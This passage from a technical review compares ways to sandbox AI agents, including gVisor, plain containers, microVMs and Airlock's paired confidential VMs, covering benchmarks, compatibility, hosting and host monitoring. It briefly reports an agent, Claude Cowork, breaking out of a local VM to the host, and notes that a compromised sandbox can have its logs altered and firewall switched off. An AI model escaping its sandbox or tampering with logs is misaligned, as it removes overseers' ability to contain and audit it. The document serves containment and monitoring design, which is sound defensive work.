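The prime-number test supports the gVisor project's claim about calculation. Moore and Zenla say Firecracker did poorly because the software connecting it to the container system used the available processors badly. gVisor did much worse in a web server test of 10,000 requests, at 220 milliseconds against 15 for Docker.

Moore and Zenla also timed the compilation of the Linux kernel, which is closer to a large search because it reads thousands of files. Edera was 5% slower than Docker, 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. Kata's virtual machine therefore had little advantage over gVisor on this job. Moore and Zenla work for the company that makes Edera, so they had an interest in showing that its rivals are slow.

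Other workloads have far less overhead. Engineers at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, wrote on the gVisor blog in 2021 that 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%, after they had worked hard to remove bottlenecks. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20–40% longer.

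Two other tests from 2026 contain no timings. Red Hat's July comparison of OpenShell and Kata, which the company called "benchmark data", recorded only which attacks succeeded. Tencent's comparison of gVisor with ordinary containers measured only whether programs gave the right results.

### How much of this does the model's latency hide?

*Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median time of 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon's cloud in September 2026. At that speed, Alice would wait about 85 seconds for the model on a question that takes 20 rounds. If each round starts one tool, and each start takes 28 milliseconds as in EffGen, the starts would add up to 0.56 seconds, less than 1% of the time spent waiting for the model. Even if gVisor made each start five times slower, they would take only 2.8 seconds in total.

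This conclusion depends on slow model calls. The 4.23 seconds includes long replies and a client far from the server. Calls in deployed agents were faster, and *Caging the Agents* gives a range of 0.5 to 3 seconds. With half-second calls, 20 rounds take 10 seconds, so an extra 2.8 seconds would be noticeable.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 coding tasks, running Claude Code with two models in Podman containers on a 24-core desktop machine. The model took 40–45% of the time, starting the container and the agent took 31–48%, and the tools took the rest.

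This conflicts with nilenso less than it seems to. Much of the start-up time went to preparing multi-gigabyte container images for each task, whereas the worker in Megasthenes starts once and serves many questions. The slowest tools mostly ran test suites, which a code-research agent doesn't run. Exploring files and using git were lighter work.

Averages can also hide a few very slow calls. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second and accounted for less than 1% of total tool time, while the 4.9% that took more than a minute accounted for 92%. In Megasthenes, the slow calls would probably be searches through a huge repository or its whole history, so an operator should time those instead of a typical search.

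Latency hides the delay from the user, but the Sentry's extra work still uses processor time that somebody pays for, and a worker serving many people may run out of it. Each sandbox also needs some additional memory, though the gVisor project describes the amount as small and mostly fixed.

### Programs that behave differently under gVisor

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the largest published compatibility test, which ran 74,379 programming test cases both under gVisor and in ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After Tencent fixed several problems, 86.91% passed under gVisor. gVisor's small final lead is presumably noise, since many of the tests were unreliable in any environment.

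Some of the faults were in gVisor itself. One made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core when it should have used almost none. Another was a missing system call for copying part of a file.

In other cases, gVisor's slower system calls exposed existing faults. An Android project's build often failed under gVisor because one step deleted a directory while another was still writing to it, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. Slower calls could also give an attacker more time to swap a file after the worker checks it and before the worker uses it.

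*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that programs that need io_uring, or a memory feature called userfaultfd, get a "not implemented" error. ripgrep, fd and git should need neither, but an agent that runs arbitrary software is much more likely to hit this error.

### Five ways to confine an agent

nilenso considered running the tools directly on the host, in plain Docker or in microVMs before it chose gVisor. A fuller comparison should also include a process sandbox such as Sandlock, and the newer idea of giving the agent and its supervisor separate confidential virtual machines.

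| Design | Kernel | Start-up | Compatibility | Operating burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Shared with the host | Milliseconds | Almost any program that can work within the rules | No images or special hardware, but somebody has to write the rules |
| Plain container | Shared with the host | About 0.6 s | Almost all Linux programs | Ordinary Docker tools |
| gVisor | The Sentry, which makes limited calls to the host's kernel | About 0.7 s | Most programs, with some gaps | Docker, plus another runtime to install and update |
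| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel | About 2 s for a whole container | Almost all Linux programs | Guest kernels to maintain, and hosts that support virtualization |
| Two confidential virtual machines | A separate kernel for the agent and for its supervisor | Two machines have to boot | Unmodified agents and tools | Processors with special support, and modified firmware and kernels |

A process sandbox may well be enough for an agent that only examines its owner's code. Wang and Zheng argue that preparing a container is excessive for a command that runs for 50 milliseconds. But process sandboxes and plain containers both share the host's kernel, which is a serious weakness when the code comes from a stranger, as Copy Fail demonstrated.

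### Would a virtual machine be better?

nilenso liked the isolation that microVMs offer but found them "heavier operationally than what we wanted". It was looking for something that would be easy to ship and would fit into a system already built on Docker.

Speed is a weaker objection. A microVM takes perhaps 1.5 seconds longer to start than gVisor, but the worker has to start only once. Moore and Zenla point out that an operator can also start virtual machines in advance and leave them idle. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes running each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, excluding the container inside the virtual machine.

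Hosting is a bigger practical problem. MicroVMs need either a physical machine or a cloud that allows one virtual machine to run inside another, whereas gVisor also runs inside the ordinary virtual machines that cloud companies rent out. Tan and colleagues make this comparison but slightly overstate it, saying that microVMs must run on physical machines. If a cloud doesn't allow nested virtual machines, the operator has to rent a whole physical server, which Moore and Zenla priced at over $4 an hour from Amazon.

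In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) argues for full virtual machines. A coding agent may have to install a compiler or repair a broken dependency, which is hard without administrator rights. Nagashima gives the agent those rights inside a replaceable Ubuntu machine, normally one for each project, and keeps control of the host outside it. If something goes wrong, the user deletes the machine and creates another.

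Nagashima acknowledges the design's drawbacks, including memory use, boot time and the upkeep of a second operating system. An attacker who takes over the machine can read the project, steal any access token in it and switch off the firewall inside the machine. Nagashima therefore recommends the design for research projects that don't mainly depend on keeping their source code secret.

The main argument for this design doesn't apply to Megasthenes, because its agent has nothing to install. If nilenso let the agent build and test untrusted projects, a full virtual machine would probably be the better choice, since the agent would need administrator rights and compatibility with software nobody had tested under gVisor.

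Virtual machines can also have compatibility problems. *SideKernel* (2026) reports 23 tests of what a coding agent can do in five microVM sandboxes for macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19, while the other three passed 12. The tests come from the same paper that introduced SideKernel, and the sandboxes were built for different uses, so the scores are only a rough guide.

gVisor's developers reject the assumption that a virtual machine is automatically safer. The host still has to provide virtual devices, and the code for those can be more complicated than a simple system call. Some of it runs outside any sandbox. gVisor can use the same virtualization hardware through KVM, so the hardware alone doesn't settle the question. Moore and Zenla, who consider gVisor's isolation weaker than a virtual machine's, nevertheless make a related point about Firecracker and Kata: KVM is part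 of Linux, so both still depend on the host's Linux kernel.

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that Claude Cowork had broken out of a local virtual machine on a Mac and gained access to the host, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*.

gVisor did well in *AI Code Sandboxes*, which rated its security the strongest of the products it compared on five of six measures and found no published escapes in the period it covered. That was in June 2026, before the Gofer flaw that allowed one in September. The record so far doesn't give nilenso a compelling reason to switch, but an operator who already runs Kata, and has staff who know it, could reasonably put the worker there instead.

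### Airlock's two virtual machines

An ordinary virtual machine has another weakness if the agent's supervisor runs inside it. An attacker who takes over the machine's kernel can then change the supervisor's rules or logs. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to prevent this by putting the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host.

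The agent's machine has no direct access to a network or disk. It sends every file operation and connection to the supervisor's machine, which checks the request against the user's rules and carries it out if they allow it. The supervisor also holds the real credentials and gives the agent fake ones. Attackers who control the agent's whole kernel still have to go through these checks, but they could misuse any service that the rules permit.

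Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so they used a small Radxa development board and emulated the missing protection in software. For comparison, they ran OpenShell and the agent together in one confidential virtual machine.

| Time per task | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
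| Waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Total | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

A one-third increase in local work therefore made the user wait only 7% longer. Local tool calls were no slower in tasks that mainly used the disk, which is encouraging for a code-research agent. In separate tests, reading cached files was within 1% of normal speed, but forcing each small write onto the disk took 2.5 times as long. Transfers between the two machines were 51–70% slower than transfers between two programs in one machine.

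The baseline already ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the 7% slowdown covers only the step from one machine to two. These figures therefore don't show how much Megasthenes would slow down if it moved to Airlock. The agent also had two processors under Airlock instead of three, because the supervisor's machine used the other, and that may explain part of the slowdown. Airlock is an interesting design for agents that handle valuable credentials, but it is still a research prototype, and versions for AMD and Intel processors are future work.

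### What the host can still monitor

Security software on the host can normally see the individual programs running in a process sandbox or a plain container, but it couldn't see those inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic advises other developers to allow time early on to discuss this with their customers' security teams. A company that requires live monitoring of every process may have to reject a virtual machine, and possibly gVisor too.

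Nagashima warns that an agent with administrator rights can alter any records its virtual machine keeps, so logs from inside the sandbox can't always be trusted. Airlock sends its records to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and each new encrypted web connection waits until the service has stored the connection's record. This added 259 milliseconds per connection, and the average task took 95.0 seconds instead of 91.4.

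Megasthenes's client runs outside the sandbox, so it can still record every tool call even if an attacker controls the worker. The attacker could return false results but couldn't erase the recorded requests. The client wouldn't record anything else the attacker did inside the worker, so the operator should also log the container's network connections from the host.
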